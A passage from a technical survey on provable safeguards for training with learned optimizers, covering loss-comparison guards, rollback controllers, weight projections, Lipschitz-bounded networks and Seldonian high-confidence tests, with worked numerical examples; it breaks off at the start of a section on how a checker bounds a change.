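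Suppose the learned optimizer's copy is truly worse by 0.001, and the estimate of this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors follow a bell curve, the guard picks the wrong copy whenever the error favors that copy by more than 0.001, a tenth of a standard deviation. This happens 46% of the time, which is little better than choosing at random.

These mistakes matter less if the fallback lowers the loss a lot when the guard chooses correctly. Suppose that in each round gradient descent would lower the loss by 0.0002 and the learned optimizer would raise it by 0.0008. The loss then rises on average if the guard is wrong more than 20% of the time. Using more batches reduces the noise, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many batches.

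| Batches per comparison | Standard deviation | Wrong choices | Expected change in loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 46% | +0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 38% | +0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 16% | −0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 8% | −0.12 |

The theorem covers none of these rows, because even the last one allows some wrong choices. In real training, the differences and the noise also change over time. If the learned optimizer's proposals get much worse, the guard can detect them again, which may limit the damage.

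After publication, Vítků and colleagues repeated the circles experiment with 2,000 batches per comparison, and the instability disappeared. This fits their explanation, but they also increased the number of steps before each comparison from 10 to 2,000, which could also account for the result. Longer runs give the two copies more time to drift apart, which makes the better one easier to identify even without a more accurate estimate. The researchers fixed two other unstable runs in a similar way, but did not report repeating the most severe case, a convolutional network on which the guarded run diverged after about 100,000 steps. In that run, the guard had been switching rapidly between the two optimizers, as one would expect if its choices were close to random.

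They suggest increasing the number of batches automatically when the estimates become too close to tell apart. The number of steps between comparisons would rise in proportion, so the average computation per step would stay the same.

Private training makes the problem worse. The guard's choice depends on the exact losses of private examples, so it can leak information about them just as VeLO's loss input can, even if the gradients are noised. Clipping and noising the losses would stop this leak but lead to more wrong choices.

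### Restoring an earlier state

Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, avoids random variation between comparisons by measuring the loss on the same small set of examples every time. This probe set has 16 examples, which the optimizer does not train on. The controller works as follows:

1. The optimizer proposes new weights, along with a new state for its own memory.
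2. The controller computes the probe loss at the proposed weights and subtracts a reference value, which is a running average of the probe losses it has accepted.
3. If the difference is at most ε, the controller accepts the proposal, saves a copy of the new weights and optimizer state, and updates the reference.
4. Otherwise it restores the last saved copy and leaves the reference unchanged.

When a guard rejects a step, restoring the optimizer's state matters as much as restoring the weights. If Adam's averages still contained the gradients from the rejected step, they could make the next step bad too. VeLO has more state to restore, including its LSTM memory and averages of the loss. Models with batch normalization also keep running averages that are not ordinary weights, so a complete saved copy of the model has to include them.

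With training batches of 128 examples, the check adds roughly 4% to the computation if it evaluates 16 more examples without computing their gradients. The saved copy also takes up memory, which could be a greater burden for a large model.

The theorem assumes that the controller can restore a saved state exactly and applies the threshold at every step. It does not need convexity, smoothness or any property of the optimizer, so it passes the replacement test. There is no sampling error in the comparison either, because the bound concerns only the loss on those 16 examples. The drawback is that the loss on all other data could rise while the probe loss stays low. (Using the same probe set repeatedly causes a further problem if anyone treats its loss as an unbiased estimate.)

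Each accepted probe loss is at most the reference plus ε. From this, Or derives a bound on the whole run:

probe loss after t steps ≤ starting probe loss + tε

With ε = 0.01 per step, the loss could rise by 1,000 over 100,000 steps. The bound is vacuous over a run that long, because a ten-class classifier that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of only about 2.3.

The averaging rule implies a tighter bound, although the paper does not state it. If each new probe loss has weight α in the running average, an accepted step can raise the reference by at most αε. The total rise after t steps is then at most

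ε(1 + α(t − 1))

With α = 0.1, the bound is about 100 instead of 1,000, which is still vacuous. It is weak because the reference moves. With these settings, an optimizer that raised the probe loss by 0.001 at every step would never trigger a rollback.

Some of the known failures of learned optimizers are slow in this way. In the noisy quadratic that Harrison and colleagues analysed, an unstable optimizer might multiply the distance from the minimum by 1.001 at each step. Ignoring the noise, the part of the loss due to that distance then grows by 0.2% per step. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the controller would not reject an update until this part had reached about 0.5. It would then restore the previous step's state, where the loss is almost as high. The optimizer would propose the same update again, and the run would stall.

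A guard that compared each proposal with the lowest accepted loss instead of a running average would limit the total rise in loss to ε, however long the run. But it would also block useful steps that raise the loss temporarily, including the kind some learned optimizers depend on.

Unlike the other two guards, the controller has no fallback that makes progress, and Or does not claim that training converges. The theorem would hold even for a controller that rejected every proposal. Rollback ensures only that a rejected update has no effect on later training.

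In experiments with AdamW rather than a learned optimizer, Or trained an image classifier and a small character-level language model for 250 steps each, with 20 random seeds. To simulate a fault, the code multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. The probe loss jumped and recovered slowly without the controller. The controller lowered the peak and sped up the recovery, and it triggered few rollbacks outside the fault.

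Recovery without the controller may have been slow partly because of the fault chosen. With the usual settings, AdamW's running average of squared gradients would retain the enlarged gradients for hundreds of steps and make later steps tiny. The test therefore shows that the controller can undo a sudden, severe fault, including its effect on the optimizer's state. It provides no evidence about gradual divergence after tens of thousands of steps.

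### A proof that names the branch it leaves out

Conjugate gradient methods are hand-written optimizers that combine the current gradient g with the previous search direction:

d = −g + b · d_previous

One of several competing formulas sets the number b, and a line search then determines how far to move along d. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki, 2026) adds two very small networks that learn during the run. One can propose a value for b when the formula fails or progress stalls. The other can propose a larger first trial step after the line search has failed.

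Whatever the source of b, the final direction must pass two tests:

g · d ≤ −δ‖g‖² and ‖d‖ ≤ κ‖g‖

The direction must therefore lead downhill steeply enough, and it can't be too long compared with the gradient. Suppose g = (1, 0), the previous direction is (3, 4) and δ = 0.1. Then b = 0.5 gives d = (0.5, 2), which leads uphill. The code moves b to 0.3, the nearest value that passes, so d becomes (−0.1, 1.2). If no repair of this kind works, the code uses −g, the direction of plain gradient descent.

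The code checks the step length separately. After a failed line search, it accepts a step only if the loss falls by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease predicted from the slope. Otherwise it shortens the step and tries again. The second network sets only the first step length to try.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a smooth loss that is bounded below, but it doesn't assume convexity. Every accepted step then lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm, ‖g‖², so the gradient goes to zero. The proof uses only the final direction and the accepted step, so it would still hold if both networks were replaced by arbitrary functions. But the guaranteed decrease can be extremely small, because it is proportional to 1/κ² and the researchers set κ to 100,000.

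If no trial step passes, the program uses an emergency branch. Of up to three leftover candidates, it takes the one with the lowest loss, as long as that loss is no more than a small allowance above the best so far. Otherwise, the run returns to the best stored point. The branch can raise the loss, but repeated use can't raise it without limit because the allowance is measured from the best loss rather than a moving average.

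Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki state that their guarantees do not cover the emergency branch. In exact arithmetic it would never run, since a short enough step always passes. On a real computer, rounding can hide a small improvement. Near a loss of 1,000, for example, double-precision numbers are about 10⁻¹³ apart, so a decrease of 10⁻¹⁴ disappears. A run that enters the branch no longer meets the theorem's conditions, and an engineer can detect this by logging each entry.

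The published results do not include the number of test runs that stayed within the conditions of the theorem. On 480 test problems, each of the six modified methods solved between 9 and 30 more problems than its classical version. The best solved 414, compared with 384 for its classical version. The modified methods were slower on most problems that both versions solved, although they usually needed the same number of loss and gradient evaluations.

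It is also unclear how much the networks contributed, because the classical versions lacked both the networks and the new hand-written safeguards. In an example that the researchers selected after exploratory tests, a network made the first trial step 10,000 times longer, and the weighted number of evaluations fell from 375 to 309. In a harder example, the number fell from 1,491 to 543, but that reduction came from a hand-written recovery rule.

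## Projection onto a permitted set of weights

A projection replaces any proposed point outside a permitted set with the nearest point inside it, whereas a guard usually discards a proposal that fails its test. The simplest projections don't measure the loss, so noisy loss estimates from batches don't affect them, and their guarantee about the weights takes only a few lines to prove.

### Why the weights stay in the set

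Let C be the permitted set and let P(y) be the point of C nearest to y. Such a point exists for every finite y as long as C is not empty and includes its own boundary. Training with projection adds one operation to the end of each step:

wₜ₊₁ = P(wₜ + uₜ)

Here uₜ is the optimizer's proposal. Every value of P lies in C by definition, so wₜ₊₁ lies in C for any finite uₜ. The argument doesn't depend on the gradient, the loss or the previous weights, so it passes the replacement test even if someone replaces the whole optimizer.

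The proof requires only that P return a point of C. Choosing the nearest point helps training because it changes the proposal as little as possible, but any other point of C would give the same guarantee.

The projection has to be the last operation. Engineers often average the weights from several steps or round them to save memory. If C is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, averages of points in C stay in C. Rounding can still move the weights outside C. For example, if C limits the length of the weights to 1, it permits (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99, but rounding to the nearest quarter gives (0.75, 0.75), which has length 1.06.

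### A classifier with two weights

Suppose C contains all weight vectors of length at most 1. The projection then divides any longer vector by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

A linear classifier with these weights answers "yes" if the score w · x is positive and "no" if it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.25) gets a score of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w · δ, and

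|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

No perturbation shorter than 0.5 can therefore change the answer. The perturbation (−0.3, −0.4), which has length exactly 0.5, brings the score to zero.

The projection did not make this classifier more robust. With the weights (3, 4), the same input scores 2.5, but a perturbation of length 1 can change the score by 5, so the safe distance is also 0.5. The limit lets anyone read the safe distance directly from the score. Large safe distances still depend on training that produces high scores.

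The certificate also guarantees stability, not correctness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limits of this kind, that a certificate for a wrong answer guarantees only that the model stays wrong for all nearby inputs.

### Limits for deep networks

For a deep network f, the Lipschitz constant plays the part of the weight vector's length. It is the smallest L for which

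‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all inputs x and x′. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, also known as its spectral norm. For a ReLU it is 1. A difference between two inputs can grow by a factor of L₁ in the first layer, then by L₂ in the second, and so on, which gives

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

Ten layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten layers with a constant of 1 give a bound of 1. When there are several classes, the prediction can't change within the radius

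(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the radius is 0.57 for L = 1 and about 0.0006 for L = 1,024.

The product can be much larger than the true constant. If one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave both numbers unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Each layer's own constant is 2, which makes the product 4. The true constant is hard to compute exactly, because deciding whether a ReLU network gives the same answer throughout a region is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems is always efficient.

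A large lead for a network's top score doesn't guarantee robustness unless a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2 on one image, yet a perturbation of length 0.07 erased that lead. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 was guaranteed to keep its prediction under any perturbation shorter than 0.24.

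*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest certified image models, which have one to two billion weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On ImageNet, the best model classified 41.2% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 36/255. A model trained for a radius of 1 classified 22.4% correctly with that larger guarantee. Without perturbation, the two models' accuracies were 57.0% and 41.0%. The smaller radius is so small that changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels out of 255 uses all of it.

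### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. These layers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by factors that depend on the input, so the slope keeps growing as the input grows, as it does for the function x².

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) bounded a transformer's Lipschitz constant by changing the architecture and limiting the weight matrices after every training step. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input. Even if the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so 24 such additions could give a constant of about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead, which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. They also scaled down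 the attention scores, removed layer normalization, and calculated a limit on the activations at each layer, because attention has a finite constant when its inputs are bounded.

They trained models with 145 million weights on internet text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly.

| Limit on each matrix's norm | Lipschitz bound of the whole model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
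| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, no limit | None | 39.4% |

(The norm here is a rescaled version of the spectral norm, and the two are equal for square matrices. The model with a limit of 16 trained on four times as much text as the others.)

The bound grows quickly because the limits multiply. With a limit of 16, a block of two matrices can have a constant of about 227. The limits on the activations, which the attention bounds depend on, also grow from layer to layer.

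A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is vacuous. Even if the top score exceeded the next by 10, the guaranteed radius would be less than 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the rounding error in any input. The model's real sensitivity is probably much lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary transformer. But this was measured on ordinary text, so it doesn't bound the model's response to unusual inputs.

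The results were better on an easier task. A transformer with about two million weights, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a public baseline that Newhouse and colleagues say may not have been well tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate. The one trained with Muon and capped weights had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon-trained classifier also kept more of its accuracy on images perturbed to fool it.

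Apart from the certificate, the weight limits also helped keep training stable. The 145-million-weight models trained stably without layer normalization, and the same architecture diverged when the researchers removed the limits. However, according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Exact and approximate caps

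To project a matrix exactly, the code computes its singular value decomposition and lowers every singular value above the limit to the limit. The decomposition is slow on GPUs, so researchers usually use a faster method instead. The table shows the effect of several methods on a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5 when the limit is 1.

| Method | New singular values | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
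| Exact projection | 1, 1, 0.5 | Always |
| Spectral normalization: divide by the largest singular value | 1, 0.67, 0.17 | If the code doesn't underestimate that value |
| Nearest orthogonal matrix | 1, 1, 1 | Always |
| Spectral hammer: lower only the largest singular value | 1, 2, 0.5 | If no more than one value is above the limit |
| Spectral soft cap, set for updates of norm 0.1 | 1.64, 0.79, 0.50 | If the update is no larger than planned |

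The spectral soft cap, which Newhouse and colleagues designed for Muon, needs only matrix multiplications. It replaces each singular value x with x − αx³, then replaces the result y with y + αy³. The strength α must be large enough to offset the most that one update can add to the spectral norm. If the limit is 1 and no update has a spectral norm above 0.1, the largest singular value after an update is at most 1.1, and α = 0.159 reduces 1.1 to just under 1. Smaller singular values end up lower than that, so the matrix meets the limit after every step.

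Unlike the proof for exact projection, this proof depends on the size of the proposal. If a faulty optimizer raised a singular value to 10, an exact projection would return it to 1. The soft cap with α = 0.159 would turn it into about 526,000, because the cubic terms dominate for large values.

Muon meets the condition because orthogonalization makes all the singular values of its updates roughly equal to the learning rate η. Newhouse and colleagues used a version of orthogonalization that keeps them from exceeding η. AdamW controls the typical size of each entry in an update, but the entries can combine to produce a large spectral norm. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 update equals η, its spectral norm is 1,000η. The researchers therefore give no guarantee for AdamW. The spectral hammer was the only method that gave AdamW a competitive trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound, but it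 lowers only one singular value, and a single update can push several over the limit.

### Which learned optimizers could use the cheap cap

The soft cap works with a learned optimizer only if hand-written code limits the spectral norm of every update. Optimizers that multiply a direction by an exponential have no such limit. The limit in Choi and colleagues' optimizer grows with the gradients, so nobody can set α in advance.

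Celo2 comes closer because its updates have a fixed overall length. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with η = 0.001, that length is 1. If orthogonalization makes all the singular values equal, the update's spectral norm is about 0.03. But if the network's output stretches only one direction, orthogonalization can't add the others, and the spectral norm is 1.

The published formula for α does not enforce the limit after an update that large. With a limit of 1 and an update of norm 1, the formula gives α ≈ 0.1375, which reduces a singular value of 2 to 1 but reduces 1.5 only to about 1.19. A larger α would enforce the limit, but it would also shrink the weights more than necessary after ordinary updates.

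An engineer could instead replace Celo2's last rescaling with Muon's, so that no update has a spectral norm above η. Any finite output from the network would then be safe to cap. However, Celo2's network was meta-trained with the original rescaling, so the change might make it a worse optimizer. Exact projection doesn't require this change, but it makes each step slower.

### Errors that accumulate

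Small errors in an approximate method matter because the layer bounds multiply. Spectral normalization usually estimates the largest singular value by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If stopping early leaves the estimate 5% too low, the normalized matrix has a norm of about 1.05 instead of 1. Over 24 such layers, the true product could be 3.4 times the stated one, and every certificate would be too large by the same factor. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, so that stopping early makes the certificates smaller than necessary but still valid.

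Hu and colleagues face a similar problem with LipNeXt, which keeps its matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by a small rotation at each step. An exact rotation takes too long to compute, so for small steps they use the approximation

I + A + ½A²

where A is a matrix that describes the rotation. This stretches some directions very slightly, by at most about two parts in ten million per step. Over 10,000 steps the error could reach 0.2%. In a network with 32 blocks and three such multiplications in each, the Lipschitz constant could then be 1.2 instead of 1. To prevent this, the researchers replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. They also avoid averaging the matrices directly, because the set of orthogonal matrices is not convex.

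Ordinary programming errors can be more serious than drift. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of a published certification program found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of digit images, even though attacks succeeded within the certified distance. The guarantee therefore depends on the code that computes norms and radii, including how that code rounds.

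### FISAR: projecting a learned optimizer's updates

*FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) puts a learned optimizer inside a projection. The model it trains is a control policy, a network that chooses a robot's actions. The policy must keep certain average penalties, such as the penalty for hitting an obstacle, within a limit. Each requirement has the form C(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the policy's weights.

The set of weights that meet these requirements has no simple description, so the researchers project the direction of the update instead. An LSTM proposes a direction d, and the projection adjusts it so that

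∇C(θ) · d ≤ −αC(θ)

for a positive constant α. If the policy is exactly at the limit, the direction can't increase the cost. If the policy is within the limit, the cost may rise, but more slowly as the remaining room shrinks. If the policy is over the limit, the cost must fall.

With several requirements, finding the nearest permitted direction normally takes an iterative solver. Sun and colleagues measure distance in a different way, chosen so that a formula gives the answer. They collect the requirements into one matrix inequality, Ad ≤ b, and compute

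λ = max(0, Ad − b)
d′ = d − Mλ, where AM = I

Multiplying the second line by A gives Ad′ = Ad − λ, which is never above b. This holds for any finite d, so the guarantee about the direction passes the replacement test for the LSTM. The guarantee holds only if the gradients of the requirements are linearly independent, so there can't be more requirements than weights.

The guarantee about the policy itself is weaker. The theorem describes training as continuous motion, in which a policy that starts within the limits never leaves them. Actual training moves in discrete steps, which can cross the limits. Suppose C(θ) = θ₁² + θ₂² − 1 and the policy is at (1, 0), on the edge of the permitted circle. The direction (0, 1) passes the test because it runs along the edge. A step of 0.1 in that direction leads to (1, 0.1), where C = 0.01 and the policy is slightly outside the circle. Shorter steps reduce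 the error but don't remove it. In reinforcement learning, the costs and their gradients are also estimated from sampled runs, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in these estimates.

In tests with five random seeds, a simulated particle had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The method's constraint violation fell almost monotonically until the policy met the requirements. CPO, a hand-written method for the same kind of problem, reached a similar reward, but its violations were much noisier. A version of PPO with penalties never met the requirements. On a separate problem with a quadratic loss and one quadratic constraint, the method's violation fell to zero, and its final loss was comparable to that of unconstrained optimizers.

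Sun and colleagues argue that a learned optimizer is needed because a projected gradient may no longer improve the reward. Their experiments don't settle this, since they ran Adam, RMSProp and gradient descent only without the projection. With the ordinary measure of distance, if the policy is within the limits, a projected gradient still points in a direction that improves the reward unless the projection reduces the gradient to zero. The concern therefore applies mainly to policies that start outside the limits and to the special distance measure in their formula.

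### SCPO: projecting with test runs

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) presents SCPO, a method for safety requirements whose gradients cannot be calculated. SCPO adds a neural network to a simple backup controller that is already known to be safe. The network's output is zero at first, so the combined policy begins training exactly as safe as the backup controller.

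The program measures safety by running the policy in a set of test scenarios. Each run is a rollout, and a safety score g(θ) of at most zero means that the policy passed. To predict the score after a weight change Δ, the method assumes that g is smooth nearby:

|g(θ + Δ) − g(θ) − ∇g(θ) · Δ| ≤ (ℓ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

for all changes no longer than a limit r. The constant ℓ limits how sharply the score can curve. The program also keeps a list of recent weight changes and their measured scores, and looks for the combination of them that is closest to the proposed update and certain to be safe under this assumption. The size of this calculation depends on the number of stored changes and requirements rather than the number of weights.

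With only one stored change, the method simply decides what fraction q of the proposed update to take. The assumption implies

new score ≤ (1 − q) · g(θ) + q · g(θ + Δ) + (ℓ/2)(q² + q) · ‖Δ‖²

Suppose the current score is −0.5, the full update has length 1 and would give a score of 0.3, and ℓ = 0.4. The right side is then −0.5 + q + 0.2q², which stays at or below zero up to q = 0.46, so the policy takes 46% of the update. A straight line between the two measured scores would have allowed 62.5%, so the curvature term shortens the step by about a quarter.

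The weak point is ℓ, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. Cao and colleagues estimate it from the stored changes, but their estimate could easily be too low, so they rerun the test scenarios before accepting an update. If the new policy fails, the program increases ℓ and recalculates. This check makes the method a guard as well as a projection. Every accepted policy has passed the scenarios, even if the smoothness assumption was false, and a poor estimate of ℓ mostly wastes computation.

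The proof that the controlled system stays stable across a whole region of starting states requires the conditions to hold at every state in that region. In practice, the program checks only a finite number of cases, so the proof does not establish safety outside the tested scenarios. The theory also assumes that the system is deterministic, so that a policy that passes a scenario once will pass it again.

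In the first experiment, a network learned to imitate a curve that went beyond the permitted range of −1.4 to 1.4. The program checked the network's output at 64 points. The trained network followed the curve within the range and levelled off at the limits, while a version with a penalty instead of a projection violated them. In the second experiment, a controller for a simple moving object learned from a harmful expert, whose aggressive and noisy commands often failed to bring the object to its target. The learned controller became more like the expert but still brought the object to the target from the states where the backup controller did, according to estimates on a grid of states.

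SCPO uses ordinary gradient steps, but its safety argument would also hold for updates proposed by a learned optimizer, provided the code limits their length to r. The proof that the training loss falls at every step would not apply, because it requires the proposed update to point along the negative gradient. Cao and colleagues say the main limitation is excessive caution, because the projection can shrink or recombine updates but doesn't find new directions that are both safe and useful.

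### Where projected training ends up

Projection keeps the weights in the permitted set but doesn't ensure that they converge to a good point there. If an optimizer's update is always +10 for a weight with a permitted range of −1 to 1, projection sets the weight to 1 at every step, whatever the loss.

Projection can also lead a working optimizer to the wrong place. Take the loss

½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²

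with the requirement a + b ≤ 1. The best permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25, and gradient descent with projection finds it. Now suppose the update rule multiplies the gradient for a by 3. Without the requirement, both rules reach (1, 1). With it, the second rule stops at (0.75, 0.25), where the loss is 0.3125. The proposal there moves both weights up equally, and the projection moves them straight back.

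Adam and most learned optimizers scale the gradients of different weights differently, so they can stall in the same way. Sun and colleagues included the projection in meta-training so that the learned optimizer can adapt to it. Guaranteeing convergence requires further restrictions, such as making the learned term fade, as Martin and colleagues did with the term they added to projected gradient descent.

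### Invalid numbers

The proof applies only when the proposed weights are finite. Code for a length limit typically rescales the weights only if their length exceeds 1. That test is false when a weight is "not a number" (NaN), so the code leaves the invalid value in place. An infinite weight does trigger the rescaling, but dividing infinity by infinity produces NaN.

Large finite weights can also make the projection fail. A common 16-bit format can't represent values above 65,504, so squaring a weight of 300 overflows to infinity. The code then divides every weight by an infinite length and sets them all to zero, which is permitted but useless.

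The remedy is to check that every entry of the proposal is finite before projecting, keep the previous weights if any entry is not, and calculate lengths in a format with a larger range. The guarantee then covers anything an optimizer can output.

### Complicated sets

Projecting weights onto a range or a length limit takes one line of code. When the weights have to satisfy several conditions at once, finding the nearest permitted point is itself an optimization problem. Projecting onto each condition in turn doesn't generally give the nearest point that satisfies all of them. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) uses Dykstra's algorithm, which repeats the separate projections with a correction each time. For linear conditions, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, but stopping after a few rounds can leave the point slightly outside the permitted set.

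Curved constraints are harder to enforce than linear ones. *ENFORCE* (2025) projects a model's outputs instead of its weights. The projection is exact when the constraints are linear in the outputs. Otherwise, it projects onto a linear approximation, recalculates the approximation and repeats until the error is below a chosen tolerance. *HardNet++* (2026) also projects outputs repeatedly. It proves that they approach the permitted set under smoothness assumptions, but not that they reach it in a finite number of steps. In both cases, the guarantee has to include the remaining error, or the engineer has to aim for a slightly smaller set so that outputs just outside it are still permitted.

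A learned optimizer can sometimes avoid projection altogether. *Neural Conditional Gradients* (2018) builds on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which picks a point s in the permitted set and moves part of the way toward it:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)wₜ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1

If the set is convex and the run starts inside it, the weights never leave it. The algorithm chooses s by minimizing a linear function over the set, which can be much easier than finding the nearest point. Muon with weight decay has the same form, where γ is the learning rate times the decay strength λ, and s is a matrix whose singular values all equal 1/λ.

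## Checks on the finished model and on the record of training

Guards and projections act during training. Other guarantees come from testing the finished model and don't depend on how the optimizer found the weights. Such a test can measure acceptable behaviour directly, but the result counts as a guarantee only if the engineers keep the test data out of training and decide in advance what happens if the model fails.

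### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out rules of this kind. They call algorithms that follow them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, so that a model with weights θ is acceptable if g(θ) ≤ 0. The user also chooses δ, the highest tolerable probability of releasing an unacceptable model. A typical Seldonian algorithm then has four steps:

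1. Divide the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to train a single candidate model, by any method.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The promise has the form

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is all the data, a is the whole four-step procedure and a(D) is its result. The probability concerns the random draw of the data, and "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable.

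Suppose a spam filter is allowed to block at most 1% of legitimate mail, δ is 5%, and D₂ contains 1,000 legitimate messages. A filter with a true blocking rate of 1% would block four or fewer of these messages 2.9% of the time, and five or fewer 6.6% of the time. The engineers should therefore release the filter only if it blocks at most four. A filter that blocks more than 1% of legitimate mail would pass this test less often.

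This calculation passes the replacement test, because it would be the same for a filter trained with Adam, VeLO or a random number generator. The trusted part is the definition of g, the sampling of D₂ and the code that runs the test. However, the candidate must not depend on D₂, just as engineers can't use test tasks to choose between optimizers. Someone who tries several learning rates with Celo2 should use D₁ to choose among the resulting filters and test only the chosen one on D₂.

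The promise limits the chance that a run releases an unacceptable model to 5%, so it also doesn't guarantee that 95% of released models are acceptable. Suppose a learned optimizer fails on a new kind of task, and all 1,000 companies that use it get filters that block slightly more than 1% of legitimate mail. The test would reject about 971 filters and release about 29, all unacceptable. The promise would still hold, because fewer than 5% of the runs released a bad filter. A procedure that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the promise, without ever producing a model.

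The choice of statistical bound matters too. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions. Student's t-test, a common example, assumes an exactly bell-shaped error. If the filter blocked none of the 1,000 messages, the sample would have no variation and the t-test would give an upper bound of zero, while the correct bound is 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, but with 1,000 messages it adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured rate, and no filter could meet the 1% limit with fewer than about 15,000 messages.

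### What the first Seldonian algorithms achieved

One of the 2019 experiments predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the average errors was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the researchers' website, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*. Two Seldonian versions kept the gap within the researchers' limit of 0.05 and always found a solution.

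A second experiment adjusted insulin doses for type 1 diabetes in a simulator of human metabolism. The standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original doses with one to five months of data. It avoided the harmful doses because it changed the treatment only when the evidence was strong enough, which a penalty in the loss doesn't require.

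Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Mistakes in the test data cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of a bank whose mail is all labelled "spam", a filter that blocks the bank's mail would fail a test with correct labels, because the bank sends 5% of the legitimate mail. If D₂ has the same wrong labels as the training data, the blocked mail doesn't count as legitimate and the filter can pass.

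### Seldonian tests for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the same test to language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human comparisons of answers. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. During training they made the limit stricter than necessary, so that the language model would be more likely to pass the final test on held-out prompts.

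With δ = 0.1, they repeated the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. Thirty trials without a failure imply a failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the experiment is just large enough to support the guaranteed limit of 10%.

The guarantee covers harm as scored by the cost model. If the cost model fails to recognize some kind of harmful answer, the test will miss it too, so the cost model must be trusted. The limit also applies to the average cost, so a set of ninety-nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 100 would meet a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but they mention that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

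*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else trained. A company could still run the safety test on such a model with fresh data, but if the model failed, the company would have no procedure for producing a better one.

### Comparing new predictions with old ones

A company that already has a trusted model may want a different promise, namely that an update won't make any prediction much worse. The Reference-Tail Trust system, introduced earlier, provides this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items. Whatever changes its learned module proposes to the old network's internal states, every class keeps at least a fixed share of its old probability:

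p_new ≥ e^(−H) · p_old

In their main experiment, Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez set H = 1, which allows a probability to fall to 37% of its old value. If the old network gave class A 60% and class B 40%, the new prediction must give A at least 22%, so B can have up to 78%. The predicted class can therefore change, even from the correct class to a wrong one. Whatever the correct class is, the loss on that item can rise by at most H, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

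A second limit applies to each call, which is one request for predictions on many items. For each item, the code calculates the largest possible rise in loss, whichever class is correct. The average of these rises must not exceed 0.05. If all items count equally, at most 5% of them can reach the full allowance of 1.

### How the checker bounds a change

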